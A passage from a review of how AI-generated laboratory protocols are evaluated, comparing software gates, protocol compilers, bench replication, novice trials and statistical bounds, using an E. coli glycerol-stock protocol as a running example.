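Part of the gap arises because a quality score gives partial credit, while a gate rejects the whole program for one error. Longer programs have more chances to go wrong. If each of 40 commands has an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, only 13% of programs pass. At 99.9% per command, 96% pass. The results by difficulty fit this explanation, since harder tasks presumably need longer programs. The best general-purpose model passed the gates on 80% of the easiest tasks, but no general-purpose model reached 41% on the middle tier or 21% on the hardest. ProtoPilot stayed between 93% and 97% on all three tiers.

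Misreading the protocol doesn't explain the gap. GLM-5.1 had the lowest pass rate but almost the highest fidelity score, and seven other systems had higher fidelity scores than ProtoPilot.

Knowledge of the vendor's software probably explains much of the rest. Jiang and colleagues ran a further test with 34 tasks on each of four robots. LabScript-AI passed 56% of the tasks on AlphaTool, 32% on Opentrons' OT-2, and 9% on Tecan's EVO. The biology doesn't depend on the brand of robot, so most of this difference must come from the software. ProtoPilot passed 85–91% on each of the four. But familiarity with one vendor isn't enough, because OpenTrons-AI, built specifically for the OT-2, passed only 32% on it.

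ProtoPilot also had better preparation. Its coding agent keeps a library of routines, which it writes using information about the SDK and improves with code checks and feedback from earlier runs. Jiang and colleagues don't say what documentation the other models received. A model that has never seen AlphaTool's commands could plan an experiment correctly and still fail. A fairer comparison would give every model the same manual and error messages, and would show which gate each program failed. The reported gap is good evidence that a general-purpose model needs extra tools to program this robot, but weak evidence about which system writes better protocols.

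### The right device, accepted code and the intended experiment

Li and colleagues separately measure three things that a single pass rate would combine. Their system, LabCompiler, divides a protocol into units of work and assigns each to one of 45 devices or to a person. Steps 3 to 5 of the glycerol protocol could form one unit, because a pipetting robot can do all three on the same vial. Step 6 would go to a person because none of the 45 devices is a freezer, so even the reference protocol would fail if the score required full automation.

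For the test, experts divided 100 protocols into 643 units, 376 for devices and 267 for people. The three scores work as follows:

- *Routing* is the share of units that go to a suitable device or, where appropriate, to a person.
- *Acceptance* is the share of the device units with code that meets the device's limits and passes its simulator. Eight of the 45 devices have no simulator, so for these the code only has to match a list of permitted commands and ranges.
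- *Fidelity* is a grade from two model judges, who rate whether the code has the right actions, conditions and logic. A device unit without runnable code gets 0.

The fidelity score counts units with no accepted code as zero, so it understates how accurate the accepted code was. More than a third of LabCompiler's units had no accepted code, which lowered its score to 53.8. The last column divides fidelity by acceptance to give a rough estimate for only the code that the devices accepted.

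| System | Routing | Acceptance | Fidelity | Fidelity of accepted code (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabCompiler | 74.7% | 63.3% | 53.8 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 50.4% | 46.4 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2% | 48.2% | 42.3 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.7% | 29.4% | 25.5 | 87 |

LabCompiler's lead in fidelity seems to come entirely from getting more code accepted. Its accepted code may be slightly less faithful than Claude Opus 5's, although the extra units it ran could be the harder ones. LabCompiler is built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so comparing the first and last rows shows what the added structure contributes. The structure more than doubles acceptance but hardly changes the fidelity of code that runs. DeepSeek alone has a poor routing score, since sending every unit to a person would score about 42%.

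Even with an estimate of 85 or 92, code can still run and carry out the wrong experiment. Suppose the glycerol program transfers 0.05 mL instead of 0.5 mL. The pipette can do this, so the device accepts the command, and the vial ends up with under 5% glycerol. ProtoPilot's second gate should catch this error because the volume differs from the one in the protocol. A program that draws 0.5 mL from the broth bottle instead of the glycerol bottle is harder to catch because all its numbers are right.

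Code can also faithfully reproduce an error in the protocol. If the protocol mistakenly gives 73 °C instead of 37 °C, code that uses 73 °C matches it. A translator that corrected the temperature would help the scientist, but its code would no longer match the protocol and could fail the parameter gate. Li and colleagues avoid this conflict by checking and repairing the protocol before they generate any code, and by recording each change. They call a protocol that passes this stage "verified", but specify that this doesn't mean it has been proven scientifically correct or run successfully in the laboratory.

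### Protocol languages with a compiler

Scientists can also write the protocol itself in a formal language. A compiler then translates it into instructions and rejects anything that breaks the language's rules. The best-known example in chemistry is XDL, which has commands such as Add, Stir and Filter. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of language models in chemistry, describes how XDL's compiler adapts a procedure to a particular robot. It also describes a GPT-4-based system that translates chemistry papers into XDL, tests the result on virtual hardware and corrects the errors.

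Biology has several languages for writing protocols. *Towards autonomous biology* (2026) introduces the Biology Protocol Language (BPL), in which every quantity has a unit, every reagent has a declared physical form, and the compiler tracks the state of every container. A type check catches a value of the wrong kind, such as 37 mL where a temperature belongs. A state check catches an action that is impossible at that point in the protocol.

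In the glycerol protocol, a state check can tell an impossible reordering from a harmless one. Suppose the compiler records how much each container holds and whether the contents are liquid or frozen. The culture tube starts with 5 mL and the vial is empty. The vial holds 0.5 mL of liquid after step 3 and 1 mL after step 4. Mixing requires a liquid, so the compiler allows step 5, and step 6 changes the state to frozen. If someone swaps steps 5 and 6, the compiler reports an error because the vial is already frozen when it reaches "Mix". It accepts a swap of steps 3 and 4 because an empty vial can receive either liquid first. SCORE and BioPlanner's edit distance couldn't tell these two swaps apart.

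The same record reveals the error in trying to fill twenty vials with 0.5 mL each from 5 mL of culture. The tube is empty after ten vials, so the eleventh transfer fails.

A compiler's error messages can also help a model correct its work. In the BPL study, a language model translated 300 published protocols into BPL and revised each translation until the compiler accepted it. The translations scored 95.1 for fidelity to the originals. A faithful translation would also keep any scientific mistakes in the original that the compiler has no rule against.

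Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2018), in *BioScript*, show more exactly what a compiler can guarantee. BioScript is a language for small chips that move droplets of liquid around. Its compiler enforces two main rules:

- A program can't use a liquid again after an earlier step has used it up.
- A program can't mix chemicals from groups that US government agencies list as incompatible.

The compiler flagged all five real accidents in the test set and accepted the ordinary procedures. Ott and colleagues also proved that a program that passes the check never reaches a step that breaks these rules. Chemists who need a hazardous reaction can override the check.

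The proof covers only the rules in the language. BioScript's compiler doesn't check temperature, acidity, volume or concentration, so it would accept a culture at 73 °C. Ott and colleagues name these checks as the next things to add. They hope a later version could guarantee that biological material stays within a range set by the user, which would catch this error.

### The glycerol protocol on a real robot

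Opentrons sells a module that heats and shakes samples on its robots. According to the company's *Heater-Shaker* page, it heats to between 37 and 95 °C and shakes at 200 to 3,000 rpm. The wrong-temperature version is well within these limits, provided the culture is small enough for a plate that fits the module. A protocol that shook the culture at 180 rpm would be out of range, although the bacteria would grow just as well.

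The temperature limits can cause a correct protocol to fail and an incorrect one to pass. A culture can also grow at 30 °C, but the module's software rejected any target below 37 °C until Opentrons removed the minimum in version 2.25 of its programming interface. Before then, a program that set 30 °C would have failed, while one that set 73 °C would have passed even though that temperature kills the culture. The company's separate *Temperature Module* accepts targets from 4 to 95 °C, so it would also accept 73 °C but reject the -80 °C used to preserve the culture.

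Vendors also differ in how strict their checks are, so the same program could pass with one vendor and fail with another. In Agilent's *Troubleshooting* guide, a setting outside the permitted range is an error that the user must fix before the run can continue, but a pipetting task with no tips on the pipette is only a warning, and the software can carry on. UniteLabs, which supplies laboratory automation software, says its simulator finds mistakes in arithmetic, numbering and order, but not collisions or blocked pipettes. The company says it left out physics deliberately, because a wrong physical model would give users false confidence.

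The table compares three kinds of check on the altered versions and on the version that freezes the vial before mixing. It assumes that a person handles the freezer and that the code follows the protocol exactly.

| Version | Does it work? | ProtoPilot's gates | Compiler that tracks volumes and states | The same compiler with a goal and safe ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong temperature | No | Pass if the heater reaches 73 °C | Pass | Fail |
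| Missing glycerol | At first, then worse with each thaw | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Frozen before mixing | No, the liquids stay separate | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Reordered | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The missing-glycerol version passes the first two checks because culture can be moved into a vial and frozen without glycerol. A checker needs the protocol's goal to identify the error. If the goal specifies a final glycerol concentration of 15–25%, the compiler can calculate that the vial contains none. If the materials list still includes glycerol, a simpler check could also warn that no step uses it.

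The checker also needs a rule that *E. coli* cultures must not go above 45 °C, the highest temperature at which both of Guyot and colleagues' strains still grew. With the goal and this rule added, it judges all four versions correctly. A biologist has to write both, but a growth range for *E. coli* can be used to check thousands of protocols, whereas a reference protocol covers only one procedure. The limit should apply only when a later step requires live cells, because some protocols deliberately heat *E. coli* to 95 °C to break the cells open and release their DNA.

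### Following a protocol without guessing

Researchers rarely measure whether a person could follow a generated protocol. Jiang and colleagues used a rubric with a category for how operable and coherent the text is. ProtoPilot scored 96.7 in that category, compared with 82.0–86.5 for general-purpose models working inside agent software. These scores come from rating the text, not from watching anyone try to use it.

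LabCompiler's repair stage comes closer to a usable score. It looks for details that the protocol leaves unspecified and fills them in only when it has evidence. It sorts the remaining gaps into those that block the protocol and those that can wait for a person to decide. An evaluator could score a protocol by counting such gaps. The one-line glycerol protocol leaves at least five for a newcomer: which medium to use, what temperature, how fast to shake, how much glycerol to add and what kind of tube to use. An experienced microbiologist might find none, so the evaluator has to state which reader the count assumes.

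Formal languages can help people as well as robots. The Bioprotocols Working Group maintains LabOP, an open language that lets users export protocols as robot instructions or as text for people. *Biocoder* (2010) describes an older language, with more than 65 protocols written in it, and reports that a person carried out an experiment from one of them. One experiment shows that a person can work from such a protocol, but not how often readers would get stuck.

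A more informative test would be to give the same protocol to several people with similar training and ask each to write down, before doing any lab work, every action they would take and its settings. Where their plans differ, the protocol is underspecified. This takes perhaps half an hour per person and uses no materials.

A protocol can do very well on this test and still be wrong. Newcomers who read the wrong-temperature version would all set the incubator to 73 °C without needing to ask a question. The missing-glycerol version is even easier to follow than the reference because it has one fewer step.

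## Running the protocol at the bench

Bench replication means carrying out a protocol physically and measuring the result. It exposes the error in the wrong-temperature version even if nobody involved knows what heat does to *E. coli*, because newcomers who followed that version would all find clear broth the next morning. But bench replication is slow, and a single run can easily be misleading.

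### What a fair test needs

The tester should set the success criterion before anyone starts, because the choice of criterion can reverse a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted several laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. One task was routine plasmid cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA into a plasmid and growing it in bacteria. Full success required two plasmids with the correct sequence, apart from a few permitted kinds of variation. A lesser goal, the milestone, required one plasmid with at most ten mutations.

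| Group | Participants | Full success | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models and internet | 77 | 12 | 22 |
| Internet only | 76 | 14 | 18 |

The language-model group did worse on one criterion and better on the other, but neither difference is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had registered both criteria in advance, so they couldn't pick the more favorable one afterwards. They did lower the required amount of DNA from 5 µg to 1 µg to match what the purification kit could deliver, but only before anyone had submitted a sample.

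A test also needs controls. A negative control leaves out something essential and should fail, and a positive control uses something known to work and should succeed. *BioMARS 2.0*, for example, tested whether certain drugs protect lab-grown retinal tissue from a toxic chemical, and included one drug already known to do so. That drug gave a better reading than the chemical alone in all three experiments. If it hadn't, a poor result for a new drug would have been weak evidence against that drug.

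A skilled operator can spoil the test by correcting errors without noticing. A technician who reads "73 °C" may set the incubator to 37 °C, and the faulty protocol then passes because nobody ran it as written. The operator should therefore follow the text literally and record every gap they fill and every correction they make. Ideally, neither the operator nor the people who measure the results should know whether a person or a model wrote the protocol. Hong and colleagues gave participants code names and mixed the samples from both groups before measuring them.

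Finally, someone should run a human-written protocol alongside the generated one, with the same reagents on the same day. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), a study with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, shows why. A robot and human scientists each ran a standard cloning protocol and a version that GPT-5 had modified. The robot got only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the humans, so its run of the modified protocol would have looked like a failure if judged alone. But the robot fell short of the humans by about the same factor on the standard protocol, so the comparison still worked. The modified version gave 2.13 times as many colonies as the standard one when the robot ran both, and 2.39 times as many when humans did.

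### A glycerol stock after one hour

In the best-known bench test of a generated protocol, O'Donoghue and colleagues made a glycerol stock of *E. coli*. They gave GPT-4 a tool for searching their collection of protocols. GPT-4 found one for overnight cultures and one for glycerol stocks, and wrote a new protocol using functions from both. A scientist judged the new protocol accurate, and the researchers then ran it. One hour after finishing, they thawed the cells and spread them on nutrient agar. Ten hours later, bacteria were growing on that plate but not on a control plate without *E. coli*. The researchers concluded that the protocol was correct.

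The run does support part of that conclusion. The wrong-temperature version would have failed this test because it leaves no living cells to spread. GPT-4's protocol used the reordered steps, so that version passed. Nothing grew on the control plate, so contaminated agar is an unlikely source of the growth.

However, the version without glycerol would almost certainly have passed too, since most unprotected cells survive a single thaw. An overnight culture contains roughly a billion cells per millilitre, so spreading 0.1 mL puts about 100 million on the plate. Even if freezing had killed 99.9% of them, 100,000 would have been left, enough to cover the plate.

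To reveal the difference, the researchers would have needed to freeze a second vial of the same culture without glycerol as a control, and to count cells instead of just looking for growth. Suppose they diluted each sample so that the same culture would have given 100 colonies before freezing. The table shows roughly what they could expect, based on the losses that Sleight and colleagues measured.

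| Readout | Reference or reordered | Missing glycerol | Wrong temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any growth after one hour in the freezer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colonies after one thaw | Close to 100 | About 65 | 0 |
| Colonies after ten thaws | Fewer, but far more than 2 | About 2 | 0 |

One plate per sample isn't quite enough for the second row, but several would be, because chance alone moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10. Repeated thawing gives a clearer answer and resembles how a lab uses a stock, but it doesn't show what happens over years of storage. This protocol was meant for long-term storage, which one hour hardly tests.

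The operator also had to make some decisions. The generated protocol adds ampicillin to the broth, although the request didn't mention an antibiotic. *E. coli* can't grow in ampicillin without a resistance gene, so the operator presumably chose a resistant strain. The protocol calls for shaking but gives no speed. It says to add 0.5 mL of glycerol but gives the concentration only in a comment beside the code. Someone who missed the comment and used pure glycerol would have ended up with a 50% stock. Any microbiologist can easily sort out these points, but the run then tests the microbiologist as well as the protocol. O'Donoghue and colleagues report only one run.

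### ProtoPilot's experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested ProtoPilot's code with software gates, then ran six of its workflows in the laboratory, all with harmless bacteria and DNA.

| Workflow | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cultures in 96 wells | Cloudiness | All 96 grew, and the blanks stayed clear |
| Diluting a culture tenfold, 12 times in a row | Cloudiness | Fell to the background level |
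| Screening colonies for a piece of DNA | PCR | 24 of 24 positive |
| Building two plasmids, three times each | DNA sequence | A correct clone in all six builds |
| Making 16 single mutations | DNA sequence | 15 of 16 confirmed |
| Assembling four DNA fragments from short pieces | DNA sequence | All four, after two revisions |

These are good results, but some readouts test less than they seem to. In the dilution experiment, the cloudiness reading started at 0.71 and fell to 0.13 after the first tenfold dilution. Clear liquid reads 0.039. The expected reading is about 0.046 after the second dilution and practically the same as clear liquid after the third. The measurement can therefore check only one or two of the 12 steps. A mistake by the robot in the fifth dilution, for example, would not have changed the curve. Spreading the diluted samples on plates and counting colonies would have tested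 several more steps.

PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and a band on a gel then shows whether a piece of the expected length is there. Sequencing reads the individual letters, so it is a stricter test and can give a much lower success rate. In the plasmid builds, all 18 colonies passed PCR but only 14 passed sequencing. In the DNA assembly, 93 of 96 colonies (97%) passed PCR, but when Jiang and colleagues sequenced 48 of those 93, they found that only 29 (60%) were correct.

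The paper reports a 100% success rate for the two plasmids because each yielded at least one correct clone. That standard makes sense for cloning, since a biologist needs only one correct clone and can discard the rest. It would be a poor standard for a glycerol stock, because nobody sorts through the vials to find a good one.

The 24 positive clones come from the third workflow, which relied on PCR alone. The published gel has a size marker and 24 samples but no negative control, such as a sample without bacteria, to show whether stray DNA in the reagents could produce the same band. The clones are therefore good evidence that the robot set up the reactions consistently but weaker evidence about anything else.

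It isn't clear why one of the 16 mutants failed. Its PCR gave 4.8 ng/µL of DNA, while the other 15 gave 160 to 187. ProtoPilot had designed another mutation at the same position in the gene, and that one worked, so the position itself probably wasn't the problem. The primers may have been badly designed, or something may have gone wrong in that one tube. Repeating the reaction with the same primers would help distinguish these explanations, but Jiang and colleagues don't report a second attempt.

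### First attempts and later ones

The DNA assembly failed twice before it worked. The first failure was in copying the vector, the plasmid that carries the assembled fragment. The reaction produced the right piece of DNA but also a large amount of unintended product. ProtoPilot redesigned the primers, and the second copying reaction gave a single product.

The second failure came at transformation, when the bacteria take up the plasmid. The plates contained ampicillin, which should have killed any cell without the plasmid, but colonies also grew on the negative control. Most of the sample plates were too overgrown to pick out single colonies. ProtoPilot suggested that the ampicillin had stopped working and that the plates had received too much liquid. It revised the protocol to use fresh plates and a smaller volume. The control then stayed empty, and separate colonies appeared on the sample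 plates.

Without the negative control, the first set of plates could have looked like a great success, because growth was the simplest readout and the plates had a lot of it.

It is debatable whether the protocol was to blame for this second failure. Old antibiotic plates can make a correct procedure fail, although a careful protocol might say to use fresh ones. The revision also changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but the colonies on the control suggest the antibiotic was at least part of the problem.

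This workflow failed on the first attempt, but both failed stages worked on the second try, after feedback. Its score therefore depends on whether feedback is allowed. Someone who has one chance to run a chatbot's protocol, perhaps with an irreplaceable sample, needs to know the first-attempt success rate. A lab that can send results back to the model may care more about the success rate after feedback. That rate means little without a limit on the number of attempts, because most procedures will eventually work if a competent person keeps reporting what went wrong.

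Human input before the run also matters. ProtoPilot asked the user about the DNA sequences, available reagents and equipment before it planned the cloning experiments, as a human colleague would. The results therefore don't show how well ProtoPilot would do from a one-line request.

### What small numbers allow

If a protocol works with probability *p*, it works in *n* independent runs out of *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. The lower 95% bound on *p* is the value at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

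*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent runs, all successful | Lower 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |

Three successes in three runs are therefore compatible with a protocol that fails more often than it works. This is a bound, not a best guess, and other knowledge can justify more confidence. Nobody needs 59 runs to believe that glycerol stocks work, because laboratories have made them for decades, but an unfamiliar protocol has no such record.

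Each of ProtoPilot's two plasmids has three successful builds, so the bound for each is 37%. The 24 positive clones count as only one success for estimating whether the protocol will work again, which gives a bound of 5%. All 24 came from one run, with the same program and the same batch of reagents, so bad reagents would probably have made them all fail together. Counting them as 24 separate successes would incorrectly raise the bound to 88%.

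If the question is whether ProtoPilot writes good protocols in general, the unit to count is the protocol. Jiang and colleagues report revisions for only one of the six workflows. If the other five count as first-attempt successes, despite the one failed mutant, the lower bound on the success rate is about 42%. This bound assumes that the six workflows are a fair sample of what users would ask for, but the researchers chose them. Running six different protocols once each would reveal more about a system than running one protocol six times, but someone who wants to rely on one protocol would learn more from repeated runs of it.

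### When a novice fails

A run can fail because of the protocol, the operator or the materials. The largest test of this kind, a trial by Hong and colleagues (mostly at the research organisation Active Site), shows how hard it is to identify the cause.

The participants had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with no written protocols and no training except in safety and in using language models. For the cloning task they received the sequences of 17 ready-made pieces of DNA and had to work out which to use. One group could use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The first table in this section shows that this group did no better at cloning than the other, but its true success rate could be anywhere from less than half to about 1.7 times the other group's.

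One explanation is that the models gave good instructions and the novices lacked the practical skill to follow them. The trial's records seemed to support this. Of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as requesting the right ones, yet only 12 made both plasmids. Most of the failures therefore appeared to happen at the bench.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people did with those materials. Many had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others. The researchers used the laboratory notebooks to record which pieces each person used in their last attempt. The 77 people in the group divide as follows.

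| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method of joining them | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and method but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The success rate is 21% if all of the original 56 are counted. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked.

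Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be" as high as 41%. People who picked the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case the others would have done worse even with a good plan. With 29 people, the margin of error is about 17 points either way. The 17 who failed with a workable plan may have failed because of a wrong temperature or a lack of time rather than clumsiness.

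The reanalysis still changes the interpretation considerably, because choosing the wrong DNA is a planning error. A program could have compared the chosen pieces with the target sequence and rejected the plan before any lab work began. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong reagents. The participants were partly responsible, because the models performed poorly when prompts were badly written. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could turn out differently.

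The trial measured what novices achieve with a chatbot, which is a different question from whether a particular protocol is correct. Participants combined the models' advice with websites and videos, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. To find out why a particular protocol fails, a tester can have a novice and an experienced biologist each run it alongside a human-written protocol for the same task. The pattern of results then points to a cause:

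- If both people fail with the generated protocol and succeed with the human-written one, the generated protocol is probably wrong.
- If only the novice fails with the generated protocol, and succeeds with the human-written one, the generated protocol probably leaves out something that the expert filled in.
- If the novice fails with both and the expert succeeds with both, the novice probably needs more practice.
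- If everyone fails with both, the reagents or equipment are the first thing to check.

Each combination needs several runs, for the reasons in the previous subsection. The operators' notes matter as much as the results, because the original count of 56 went wrong by recording what people had asked for instead of what they used.

### Improving a protocol that already works

Several bench studies start from a working protocol and ask a model to improve it. This makes a fair test easier, because the original protocol serves as the comparison.

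In the study with Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for joining two pieces of DNA. Scientists carried out the proposals, compared the number of colonies with the number from the original method, and sent the data back to GPT-5. They tested 44 versions once each over five rounds. When they retested the best eight, many showed smaller effects than before.

The best of many single measurements usually looks less impressive on a retest, because the luck that helped it doesn't carry over. If all 44 versions were exactly as good as the original, and colony counts varied by 30% from run to run, the best of the 44 would still look about 65% better by luck. OpenAI based its main claim on three new experiments, in which the best version of the joining step gave 2.6 times as many colonies and the best version of the transformation step gave 36 times as many. Together they gave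 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

The researchers also tested GPT-5's explanation that the two proteins it added to the joining step work together. Adding either one alone made the reaction worse than the original method, and adding both made it better. These tests serve the same purpose as freezing a culture without glycerol. They show that the new ingredients matter and that the gain doesn't come just from the changes in temperature and timing.

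GPT-5 has also worked with an automated laboratory at the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) describes how the system designed experiments, ran them, interpreted the data and planned the next round to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. The cost per gram fell by 40% from the previous best, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. If both figures describe the same recipe, the higher yield alone would cut the cost per gram by 21%, and the rest must come from a mixture that costs about 24% less per litre.

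OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of biology is the number of rounds a lab can get through. An automated lab can run more rounds, makes repeats cheaper, and removes the technician who quietly corrects mistakes. But cost per gram measures how good a protocol is, not whether it is correct, because it depends partly on reagent prices and a sound protocol can be expensive.

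The culture experiments in *BioMARS 2.0* measured success less directly. A robot grew retinal tissue from stem cells under ten sets of conditions in each of three rounds, and the system used earlier results to choose the conditions for later rounds. A program scored photographs of the tissue from 0 to 1 by how closely they resembled pictures of successful cultures. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.75 to 0.92 over the three rounds. The robot tested each set of conditions on three plates, but the score uses only the two plates whose results correlate best, which hides some of the variation that repeats are supposed to reveal. The score also measures only appearance, so high-scoring tissue may not function as retina.

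### Do paper scores predict bench results?

None of the bench studies in this section ran many protocols with different scores assigned on paper to see whether the higher-scoring ones worked more often, which would be the obvious way to validate such scores.

BioPlanner comes closest to linking approval on paper with success at the bench, but only for a single protocol, which a scientist approved and which then worked. The scientist also approved a second protocol, for growing a species of alga and extracting its DNA, but the lab didn't have the alga and nobody ran it. One approval followed by one success can't show whether approval predicts success. Jiang and colleagues checked their rubric against experts' rankings, which are also judgements on paper, and report the laboratory experiments separately. *BioMARS 2.0* scored 376 protocols as text, and its tissue experiments were a separate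 study.

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes LabWorkBench as a test of whether a model can link changes in real laboratory protocols to their experimental outcomes. GPT-Rosalind scores 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scores 55.8%. The answers come from experiments, which is an advantage over most rubrics, and a model that did very well on the test might make a good judge of protocols. But the data are private, and the scores measure how well the models predict outcomes, not whether the protocols they write succeed.

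The indirect evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on ProtocolQA and on questions about cloning, but those models did not help novices to clone. The notebooks suggest that many of the plans were also wrong on paper. Checking the plans themselves would have predicted most of those failures, even though the models' general test scores did not.

Judgements made on paper can also be too harsh. The transformation step that gave the largest improvement in the Red Queen Bio study involved spinning down the bacteria, removing half of the liquid and mixing the cells again before adding the DNA. Scientists generally avoid handling these cells this way because they consider them fragile, so an expert grader could easily have deducted points for the step.

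A proper comparison would need to include low-scoring protocols. Laboratories prefer to run the ones that look good, but if every protocol in a study scores above 90, the study can't show whether a protocol that scores 60 is more likely to fail. Suppose that 90% of high-scoring protocols work and 60% of low-scoring ones do. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 32 protocols in each group, each run by someone who doesn't know its score. This would be extremely expensive for month-long tissue cultures, but one technician could do it in a few weeks for simple procedures such as glycerol stocks, which take less than an hour of work over two days.
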